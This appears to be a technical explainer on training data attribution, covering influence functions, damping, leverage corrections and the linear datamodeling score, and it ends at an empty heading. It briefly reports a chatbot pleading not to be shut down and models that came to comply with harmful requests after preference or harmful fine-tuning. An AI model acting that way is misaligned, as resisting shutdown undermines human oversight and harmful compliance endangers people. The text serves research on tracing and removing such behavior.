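# The gap between attribution scores and measured changes in model behavior

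## What an attribution score claims and how the claim is tested

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. For a chosen output or behavior, such a method gives every training example a number, called its attribution score. The score is a prediction about the model that the same training procedure would have produced without that example, or with extra weight on it. Anyone who has the resources to train that second model can check the prediction.

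Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, want attribution scores because language models pick up unintended habits from datasets too large for anyone to read in full. One use of the scores is to explain a model's behavior. For example, a chatbot that begs its user not to shut it down may be repeating passages from its training text or drawing on something more elaborate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scored training text for its influence on a reply of this kind. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

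Other researchers want to use the scores to choose which training data to remove. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an open model, OLMo 2 7B, that started complying with harmful requests during preference training, though it had earlier refused them. Removing the examples that the method flagged and then retraining significantly reduced the behavior. A third use is to repair the examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions of high-scoring examples and replaced the responses. Removal is useful only if examples with large scores cause large changes in behavior, and often they don't.

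### Deriving the score

A training example may be a passage of text, or a prompt with a model response. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to every parameter, which gives the direction in which a small step raises the loss fastest. The query is the output whose origins we want to trace. A measurement function assigns the model a single number for that query, usually its loss or log-probability.

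The obvious way to find out what one example did is to remove it, retrain, and subtract the old measurement from the new one. That difference is the leave-one-out effect. Getting it for every example takes as many training runs as there are examples, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a shortcut from robust statistics. Suppose the parameters θ̂ minimize the average loss over N examples. Put a small extra weight ε on one example z, and minimize this instead:

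(1/N) Σ loss(zᵢ, θ) + ε · loss(z, θ)

The minimum moves from θ̂ to a nearby point θ(ε). The slope of the whole expression is zero at the new minimum, and the slope of the average loss was zero at the old one. Close to the old minimum, the slope of the average loss grows in proportion to the distance moved, and the factor of proportion is the matrix of second derivatives H, the Hessian. Dropping every term smaller than ε gives

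H · (θ(ε) − θ̂) + ε · ∇loss(z) ≈ 0, and therefore θ(ε) − θ̂ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the measurement function f, and dividing by ε, gives the rate at which f changes as the weight on z changes. This is the influence function:

score(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

If f is the log-probability of the query, its gradient is minus the gradient of the query's loss. The two minus signs cancel, so the score is the query's loss gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's loss gradient.

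The example's gradient describes how training on the example pushes the parameters, and it is close to zero if the model already predicts the example almost perfectly. The query's gradient describes which parameter changes the query is sensitive to. The inverse Hessian, which sits between the two gradients, accounts for how much the other training examples restrict the parameters' movement, which Koh and Liang call their "resistance". The same push moves the parameters less in a direction where a step would sharply raise the loss on other examples than in a direction where that loss is flat. The inverse Hessian can change the sign of the score. In a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving it out made every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7, when many of them were harmful.

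A model with one parameter illustrates the approximation error. Suppose it predicts the mean of ten numbers by minimizing half the squared error, the mean is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. Here H is 1, and the formula predicts that deleting the 14 lowers the mean by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9. The other nine numbers add up to 36, so the true new mean is 4 and the true drop is 1.0. The prediction is a tenth too small because the formula assumes an infinitesimal change in weight, and deleting one example in ten is a much larger change. With 10,000 numbers, the error would shrink to one part in 10,000.

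### What a score of 50 predicts

The formula gives a rate of change per unit of ε. Each training example has weight 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε = −1/N, and the predicted change is the score divided by N, with the sign reversed. With 10,000 training examples, a score of 50 for the log-probability of an answer predicts that removing the example lowers the log-probability by 50/10,000, or 0.005. An answer that had a probability of 0.70 would then have about 0.697.

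Removing many such examples could matter a good deal, if their effects add:

| Examples removed, each with a score of 50 | Predicted change in log-probability | Probability, starting from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 | 0.697 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.666 |
| 67 | −0.335 | 0.501 |
| 68 | −0.34 | 0.498 |
| 250 | −1.25 | 0.201 |

Adding the scores of individual examples assumes that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for attribution, states this assumption for the methods the library implements. Duplicate examples can easily violate it, because deleting the first may have no effect while a copy remains.

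Units also differ between papers. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each example a weight of 1 when it is in the training set and 0 when it is out, and differentiates with respect to that weight. The example that scored 50 above would score 0.005 in these units, although the prediction is the same. The meaning of the sign depends on the measurement function. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains, a positive influence marks an example that hurts the query when the function is the loss. If the function is the log-probability, a positive influence marks an example that helps.

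The effect of response length is easier to overlook. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) sums the query's loss over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, while Luo and colleagues average the log-probability over them. If the average log-probability of a 200-token response drops by 0.005, the sum drops by 1.0, and that exact response becomes only 37% as probable as before. A drop of 0.005 in the sum would be trivial, leaving the response 99.5% as probable.

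### Scores for large models

The derivation assumed that training had reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Large neural networks have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match retraining poorly in such networks. They instead use the score to estimate where the parameters would settle if training continued from the finished model with a little weight added to one example and a penalty for moving away from the finished model's parameters and outputs. They checked their calculations against this narrower definition and left open how well it captures what happens in training. A score can therefore be accurate under that definition and still be a poor prediction of what retraining would do.

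They also needed a way to handle the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every parameter. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately. It approximates a layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then re-estimates the curvature along each resulting direction from data and adds a constant λ, the damping, to keep the inverse from becoming extremely large in flat directions. Gradient similarity does not use the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) describes three versions, which use raw gradients, gradients scaled to unit length, and gradients rescaled the way the Adam optimizer rescales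 its steps. The unit-length version gives a number between −1 and 1, which can rank examples but is not a prediction about log-probability.

Damping affects the size of EK-FAC scores too. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that in fine-tuned language models the Hessian has curvature in so few directions that multiplying a gradient by its damped inverse is nearly the same as dividing the gradient by the damping term λ. Where that holds, the score is roughly gradient similarity divided by a constant the researcher chose, so halving λ roughly doubles every score without changing the model. It may not hold for a gradient that lies along one of the high-curvature directions, so researchers have to check case by case how much the Hessian affects the score.

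### From score to behavior

An attribution score predicts a change in the loss on the query, but an alignment researcher cares about the behavior rate, which is the share of responses that show the behavior according to a fixed rubric or judge. The change in loss shifts the probabilities of possible outputs, and those shifts alter the text that the model writes. The altered text may or may not change the behavior rate.

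The first step can fail for the reasons already described: an approximate Hessian, unfinished training or effects that are not additive. The second step can fail because a query is one particular text, while the same behavior can appear in many. If a refusal in one wording becomes less likely, the probability may shift to a refusal in another wording.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured a loss of this kind in a different setting, predicting a model's performance on multiple-choice questions from its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the available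 answers, and converting the results to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The correlations fell because the rescaled measures also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which fluctuate in ways that the right answer's log-probability does not reveal. An attribution score for one answer also misses these changes. Using the difference between the log-probabilities of two rival answers as the measurement function would capture some of them.

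The effect at the third step depends on how the model picks its words. If it samples at random according to the probabilities, a fall from 0.70 to 0.697 changes three or four responses in a thousand. If it always takes the most likely option, the same fall changes none. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the first has a probability of 0.70. According to the table, the model's answer would not change until the 68th deletion. If the first answer had started at 0.501, one deletion would have been enough, because the same change of 0.005 in log-probability would have lowered it to 0.4985, below the probability of the other answer.

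Such near-ties are uncommon in ordinary text. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), a study of faster text generation, compared outputs that should have been identical except for tiny rounding differences in the computation. The texts diverged at 47 distinct points. At each point, the top two candidates differed by at most 0.023 in logit, the raw score behind a probability. The median gap over all positions was 3.0, and only 1.1% of positions had a gap as small as 0.023. About a third of the texts that diverged never rejoined the original, so one flipped token can change everything after it.

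*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that, over many positions, the share with a new top token was close to the average share of probability that had shifted. The median ratio was 1.05 across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Neither study removed training data, but the rule for picking the top token is the same whatever disturbed the probabilities. At that ratio, a typical shift of 0.0035 would change fewer than four token choices in a thousand.

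In the last step, a judge grades the model's answers. For each behavior they studied in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and used another language model as the judge. A change of three or four responses in a thousand would be less than half a response on such a test. The wording of an answer can also change a good deal without changing its grade, for instance when the model still validates the user's feelings but in different words.

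Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that influence functions rely on changes in parameters, which need not track changes in behavior. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open chatbot, once on benign examples and once on harmful ones. Both runs moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points after the benign run and by 90.71 after the harmful one. This shows that distance in parameter space is a poor guide to behavior. It does not quite establish the objection to influence functions, which account for the direction of the parameter shift by multiplying it by the query's gradient.

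Using a measurement function that captures the behavior more directly closes part of the gap. The function must be differentiable, as *Concept Influence* (2026) requires for any behavior it attributes, but a judge's verdict is not differentiable. Quirke and colleagues get around this with a loss from reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge grades them, and the grades are used to weight each response's gradient. The resulting score describes an effect on what the judge rewards instead of on one fixed text, but it is still the effect of an infinitesimal reweighting of the training data.

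### Testing a score by retraining

A reader learns little from finding the top-scoring examples plausible. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that evaluations on pretraining data have not explicitly verified that high-scoring examples have the properties relevant to the behavior. Its experiments used one model trained with a set of examples that had a known property and another trained without them, so the source of the property was certain. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property.

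The direct test is counterfactual retraining, which means changing the data, training again with everything else the same, and measuring what changed. Because any deletion leaves the model with less to learn from, the result needs to be compared with a random-removal baseline, the change that follows from removing the same number of examples at random. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text that included biosecurity material, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that scored highest for performance on a biosecurity test. Loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random.

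By that comparison the scores identified the right tokens, with an effect about 21 times the baseline. The effect is modest in absolute terms, since a rise of 0.062 in the loss on an answer would lower its probability from 0.70 to about 0.66. Beating the baseline shows that a ranking contains information, but it doesn't measure how much the behavior changed. A study can beat the baseline and still find almost no change in behavior.

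Retraining also adds noise, because two runs on identical data produce different models if the random starting values or the order of the examples differ. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore split the expected squared error of any attribution method into two parts. The first is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome over many runs, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation of single runs around that average, which no method can attribute to data.

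For a single example, the scatter between runs can easily be larger than the effect of removing the example. Suppose the log-probability of an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring a leave-one-out effect of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.0025 would take 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without it. Pairing the runs helps, because two runs that share their random choices also share much of their noise. *LoRIF* (2026) used paired runs for 50 examples and 50 seeds, deleting each example from its own batch and leaving all later batches in place. This still took 2,550 training runs.

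Few groups have enough compute to test single examples this way, so most tests remove many at once. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which traces broadly harmful behavior to narrow fine-tuning data, trained 12 models for each filtered dataset, combining four random initializations with three data orders. Luo and colleagues held the data order fixed and compared each chosen set with several random sets of the same size. Other studies remove random subsets and check whether the summed scores rank the retrained models correctly, a measure known as the linear datamodeling score. Removing many examples makes the effect large enough to distinguish from noise, but it tests a sum of scores, so a failure may come from inaccurate scores or from the assumption that the examples' effects add up.

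## Predicted and measured changes in small models

In a linear regression, researchers can compute the attribution scores, delete the training examples in question and solve for the new model exactly. There is no training noise, so any difference between the predicted and measured changes comes from the attribution formula. The difference can be large even in a model with one parameter.

### Ten identical examples

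Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to twenty data points by least squares. Ten of the points are identical, at x = 3 and y = 6, and on their own would give a slope of 2. The other ten are at x = 1 and y = 1 and would give a slope of 1. The best slope for all twenty is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 190/100 = 1.9.

Deleting one copy lowers the slope to 172/91, or about 1.890. The influence function predicts this drop fairly well. The line misses each copy by 6 − 5.7 = 0.3, so the copy's gradient has size 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Dividing by the curvature of 100 gives a predicted drop of 0.0090, compared with a true drop of 0.0099. Someone who checked the copies one at a time would conclude that none mattered. But deleting all ten lowers the slope to 1.0, a drop ten times as large as the sum of the ten predictions.

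| Copies deleted | Sum of predicted drops | True drop in slope | True drop ÷ predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.0099 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.082 | 1.82 |
| 9 | 0.081 | 0.426 | 5.26 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 10.0 |

The last column depends on leverage, which is how far the model's prediction at an example's input rises when that example's own recorded answer rises by one unit. Changing one copy's y from 6 to 7 raises the slope by 3/100, and so raises the prediction at x = 3 by 0.09. In general, the leverage of an example with input x is h = xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is the Hessian of the summed loss. Deleting k identical copies also subtracts their curvature from H, and working out the new inverse gives

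true effect = (sum of the k predicted effects) / (1 − kh)

With h = 0.09, the denominator is 0.91 for one copy and 0.10 for ten. The earlier example of deleting a 14 from a set of ten numbers follows the same rule, with a leverage of 0.1.

The influence function is wrong here because it still uses the Hessian of the full dataset after copies are deleted. The ten copies supply 90 of the 100 units of curvature that hold the slope near 1.9. Deleting one copy barely changes the slope because the other nine remain. When all ten are deleted, only 10 units remain and the slope falls to 1.0. More than half of the total drop comes with the tenth deletion, so a data filter that caught nine of the ten copies would achieve less than half the effect of catching them all.

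### Single removals and groups

Koh and Liang tested predictions about removing single training images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs class probabilities, on 55,000 images and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then took the 500 training images with the largest scores for the loss on that test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

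Another test used a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters. Its training had not converged, and retraining continued from the trained parameters instead of starting from scratch. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 across the 100 most influential images.

The formula can also overestimate. Koh and Liang found that it considerably overestimated the effects of removals in a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. The second derivative at an example carries no information about how close the example is to that corner. When they computed the scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation with the changes measured by retraining was 0.95.

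Another of their experiments measured changes in the model's answers rather than its loss. They trained only the last layer of an image network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 training images. They then used influence functions to choose pixel changes too small to see, and retrained after each round of changes. Altering a single training image was enough to flip the answer on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering two flipped 77% of the 591, and altering ten flipped all but one.

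A single training example can change a small model's behavior, at least when someone designs the example to do so. Koh and Liang noticed that the alterations moved the image in a direction in which the training data varied little. Few other examples constrain the model in such a direction, so an example that lies along it has high leverage.

Earlier work left open the effect of removing whole groups of training examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) studied this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and images. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the approximation as inaccurate as they could, they grouped similar examples, such as those with similar features or gradients, or those with large scores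 of the same sign.

The predicted effects of removing groups of training examples were often badly wrong in size. Most were too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on the test example. But the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated.) A researcher could have used these scores to decide which group to remove, but not to forecast how much the model would change.

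Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the outdated Hessian. They compared the scores with a Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed group and then takes one step to the estimated new minimum. The Newton step is exact for squared error, and on most of their datasets it came very close to the retrained model. But it requires a new matrix inversion for every group, so using it to search for the group that matters most takes a lot of computation.

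Good rankings are not guaranteed either. Koh and colleagues proved that, for k copies of a single example in a classifier such as logistic regression, the Newton step equals the summed influence divided by 1 − kh, where h is a leverage that also depends on the curvature of the loss at that example. The ranking fails if the factor 1/(1 − kh) is near 1 for some groups and large for others, and they built synthetic data in which this happened. In another synthetic case, the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs.

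On a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing one worker's contributions was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) improved the correlation for linear models by adding second-order terms. These terms depend on which examples are removed together, so a group's predicted effect is no longer the sum of its members' scores.

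### Why deeper networks did worse

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran similar checks on a range of neural networks. They began with a tiny network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, for which they could invert the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between scores and retraining results was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when they trained it without. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse because the loss was completely flat in at least one direction, so they had to add damping of 0.001. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

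The scores' predictions were mostly less accurate for larger networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.87 in a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's, and 0.22 in ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. In the small network, the scores predicted the effects of the 100 top-scoring training images well, but were much less accurate for images around the 30th percentile. Scores in that range differ little from one another, so even small errors can reorder them.

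Basu and colleagues' largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. They took the 50 top-scoring training images for each of two test images, removed them one at a time, and continued training for two passes through the data. The correlations between predicted and measured changes were below 0.15. But when they continued training for two passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. The effect of one photograph in 1.2 million would be hard to detect against a change of that size, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the quality of the scores. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined the metrics and procedures used in such checks.

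Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave a different explanation for the poor match. They argued that influence functions in neural networks accurately answer a question other than "what would happen if we retrained?" To show this, they split the difference between retraining and the computed score into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because full retraining begins from the original starting parameters, while the influence function describes a small move away from the finished ones. A network with many good solutions can end up at a different one from each starting point.
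- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early. Continuing after a deletion would then mostly show the effect of more training, which the score leaves out.
- The linearization error comes from following a straight line where the true response to a change in weight is curved.
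- The solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they are differences between questions, and only the last two are errors in answering one. The question that the score does answer has its own name, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a finished model with parameters θˢ and a deleted example z, it is the θ that minimizes

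(1/N) Σ D(predictions of θ on xᵢ, predictions of θˢ on xᵢ) − (1/N) · loss(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones. If the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The first term therefore keeps the model's predictions on the training data roughly as they were. The middle term raises the loss on z, and the last keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Without the middle term, the minimum would be θˢ, even if training had stopped early, so any difference between the minimum and θˢ is due to z. This is the narrower definition that Grosse and colleagues used for large language models.

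In one comparison, Bae and colleagues deleted randomly chosen MNIST examples one at a time and measured the change in test loss in three ways. The rank correlations with the influence estimates were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
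| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, and with so few, unrelated numbers often have correlations of 0.2 in either direction. The deleted examples were also chosen at random, which makes the test hard, because most examples have little effect on any particular test image. The retraining columns therefore don't show how well the highest scores would have predicted the measured changes. The last column is still informative, because it uses the same deletions and the match is much better.

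The three gaps also outweighed the two errors in the other tasks tested, including a two-layer language model, where the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five. The balance depends on how much data is removed. In a small MNIST network, the linearization error rose sharply as more examples were deleted.

Bae and colleagues point out that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabeled examples, do not need an exact match with retraining. That argument does not apply to a developer who plans to delete data and retrain from scratch. They also think a good score should ignore the effect of extra training. This is reasonable when the comparison model is made by training the finished model further, but a model retrained from scratch for the original number of steps has had no extra training.

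### How damping changes a score

The PBRF also helps explain damping. The damped inverse Hessian divides each direction's contribution to the score by the curvature in that direction plus the damping term λ. Suppose only two directions affect a score. In a sharply curved direction with curvature 1, the product of the query's and the example's gradients is 2. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.0001, the product is −0.01. If positive scores mark helpful examples, the score is 2/(1 + λ) − 0.01/(0.0001 + λ).

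| Damping λ | Steep direction | Flat direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −100.00 | −98.00 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | −9.09 | −7.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | −0.10 | 1.72 |

The example looks harmful with damping (λ) of 0.001 and helpful with damping of 0.01. Each score is calculated correctly, but for a different penalty on moving the parameters. In the flat direction, the parameters can move far before the loss on other examples stops them, but only if training lasts long enough. Bae and colleagues cite earlier findings that stopping training early has an effect similar to such a penalty. By that reasoning, a suitable λ depends on how long the model trains, and a published score is hard to interpret without its λ.

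More damping shrinks the contribution in both of these directions. But damping can inflate the contribution from a direction where the loss curves downward, which happens in networks that have not converged. If the curvature is −0.009 and λ is 0.01, the divisor is only 0.001, and the contribution is ten times what it would be in a flat direction. Researchers often avoid this problem by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, never has negative curvature.

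More damping also makes the calculation look more accurate than it is. Bae and colleagues found that raising the damping term λ reduced the solver and linearization errors but widened the proximity gap. The score then agrees better with the PBRF, but the PBRF moves further from the result of retraining.

### Correcting for leverage

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the underestimate in simple models. The method computes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. In linear and logistic regression, this amounts to dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. For logistic regression, the leverage includes the factor ŷ(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted probability, so it tends to be small for examples that the model classifies with confidence. The correction adds almost no computing time once the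 inverse Hessian is available.

The leverage correction matters most when a model has nearly as many parameters as training examples, or more. The leverages of all the examples add up to at most the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and a million examples, the average leverage is at most 0.0001 and the correction is negligible. One of the datasets that Rubinstein and Hopkins used has 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs, each described by 2,048 features, so the average could be as high as 0.21. At that leverage, the uncorrected prediction for removing one example is about a fifth too small.

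They tested the correction with logistic regression on image, email and sound datasets, removing 0.1% to 5% of the examples at a time. The rescaled predictions were close to the true effects in nearly every case, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On the cats and dogs, the rescaled scores remained accurate, but the ordinary scores did not even rank the groups correctly, because how much they underestimated the effect depended on how the group was chosen.

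This may explain why Koh and colleagues found such good rankings. When most examples have similar leverage, the ordinary predictions are all too small by a similar factor, so their order doesn't change. The ordinary and rescaled scores agreed when there were many more examples than features, or when Rubinstein and Hopkins used strong regularization. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a single mislabeled picture to a training set of trucks and automobiles and predicted the effect of removing it. The ordinary score tended to underestimate the effect, and the rescaled score was much closer.

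All of these tests used logistic regression, and inverting the Hessian is still infeasible for very large models. Ilyas and Engstrom instead compute the influence function exactly for deep networks by differentiating through the training run.

Rescaling does not correct for duplicates, because it accounts for each example's own curvature but not for the curvature that examples share. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove an accuracy guarantee that assumes different examples affect mostly different directions, which is roughly true of random data with many features but false for duplicates. In the ten-copy example, dividing by 1 − h makes the prediction for deleting one copy exact. For deleting all ten, it raises the predicted drop in slope only from 0.090 to 0.099, while the true drop is 0.9.

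## The linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-10 and small language models

An influence function uses the curvature of the loss around one trained model to estimate the effect of deleting a training example. Another approach, which takes more computation, is to train many models on different subsets of the data and record which examples' presence is associated with better answers. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) did this for CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The usual test of attribution methods for neural networks came from that experiment.

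### Fitting scores to retrained models

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the training photographs. Each model takes 17 seconds to train, so a machine with eight GPUs can train about 40,000 a day. For every test photograph, they recorded each model's margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. A model classifies the photograph correctly when the margin is positive.

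They then fitted a separate linear regression for each test photograph:

predicted margin = θ₀ + Σ θᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if training photograph i was in the half used to train the model and 0 otherwise. The weight θᵢ estimates how much photograph i adds to the margin, averaged over random choices of the other training data. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero, so that the regression does not fit the noise in the margins. Ilyas and colleagues call the fitted regression a datamodel.

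On new random halves of the training data, the predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 models per half. Part of that agreement comes from pooling many test photographs, since an easy photograph has a large margin whichever half the model trains on. But the relation also held within each of the individual photographs plotted.

Predicting the effect of deletions from the full dataset was harder, because the regressions had been fitted only to halves of it. Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 training photographs, retrained the model, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed photographs' weights. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images. Weights fitted to subsets of other sizes, such as a tenth or three quarters of the data, also predicted the changes well, but each size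 worked better for some kinds of removal than for others.

Training 300,000 copies of a large language model is impractical, so *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the datamodel weights with far fewer models. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near the finished model, so that each example's gradient serves as its list of features. Random projection then compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers. The resulting problem is close to a logistic regression, for which a formula like the influence function works well. TRAK averages the results over several trained models to reduce noise.

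### Computing the score

Park and colleagues also needed a way to check their approximation, and introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. It takes any method's attribution scores, uses them as if they were the weights of a datamodel, and measures how well they order the retrained models. The procedure for one query is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually half its size.
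2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by their summed scores, and rank them again by the average outputs.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks.

The LDS is the average of these correlations over all queries. A value of 1 means the scores rank the subsets correctly for every query, and random scores give about 0. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, five models per subset and 2,000 test photographs. Their method reached an LDS of roughly 0.30 to 0.36.

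The same set of retrained models can be used to evaluate every attribution method on every query, so comparing methods takes little additional compute once the models are trained. Training such a set is still infeasible for large language models. For these, Quirke and colleagues offer a synthetic dataset of facts as a substitute, which requires no retraining and tests whether a method retrieves the texts that logically imply a given answer.

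### What a high LDS leaves open

Suppose a method's summed scores for four subsets are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the retrained models' losses on the query are as follows:

| Subset | Summed scores | Measured loss | Rank in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.000 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 1.001 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 1.002 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 1.003 | 4 |

Both lists have the same order, so the LDS is 1. If the scores are in units of loss, they predict a difference of 30 between subsets A and D, which is 10,000 times the true difference of 0.003. An increase of 0.003 in loss would lower the probability of an answer from 0.70 to 0.698. The LDS depends only on ranks, so it can be 1 however wrong the size of the predictions is, and even when the effect is too small to matter. The error would show up in the slope of a regression of measured changes on predicted ones.

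Random subsets also rarely produce the deletions that matter most. In the earlier example of a line fitted to ten identical points and ten others, a random half of the twenty points contains between three and seven of the copies in 98% of cases, and the slope is then between 1.79 and 1.95. Both the slope and the summed scores rise with the number of copies, so the LDS is 1. Yet the scores underestimate the effect of deleting all ten copies by a factor of ten. Only one of the 184,756 possible halves contains no copies, so a test with 100 random subsets would almost certainly miss it.

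Practitioners usually remove the highest-scoring examples, and a method can be good at finding these yet have a low LDS. Suppose 100 of 50,000 training examples each raise the output by 0.05, the rest each raise or lower it by 0.005, and the effects add up exactly. Across random halves of the training set, the 100 strong examples account for only a sixth of the variation in output because there are so many weak ones.

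| Attribution method | Correlation over random halves | Drop in output after removing its top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores for the strong examples, zero for the rest | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| Exact scores for the weak examples, zero for the strong ones | 0.91 | 0.5 |

Anyone who wanted to delete the cause of the output should choose the method with the lower correlation.

*LoRIF* provides some evidence that most real methods do not diverge like this. It compares the LDS with the tail-patch score, which measures how much the query's probability rises when the finished model is trained for one more step on only the top-ranked examples. The two measures rose and fell together across most attribution methods. The exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations instead of its gradients. However, a single gradient step is a much smaller intervention than retraining without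 the examples, and it probably favors methods that use gradients.

In a test with mT5, a multilingual language model, Park and colleagues removed top-ranked examples and retrained, which lowered accuracy on the facts in question by 34%. Their scores identified examples with a substantial effect, even though the method's LDS on CIFAR-10 was modest.

Another limitation is that the output in step 2 is nearly always a loss or a margin. In tests on language models, it is often the loss on a whole document, which may not change at all when the model starts answering questions differently. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) raises a similar objection for image generators. A user may want to know which training pictures taught the generator a particular shape or style, but a single number for the whole image summarizes that poorly, and the LDS can understate the relevance of pictures that contain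 that shape or style.

### How many deletions flip an answer

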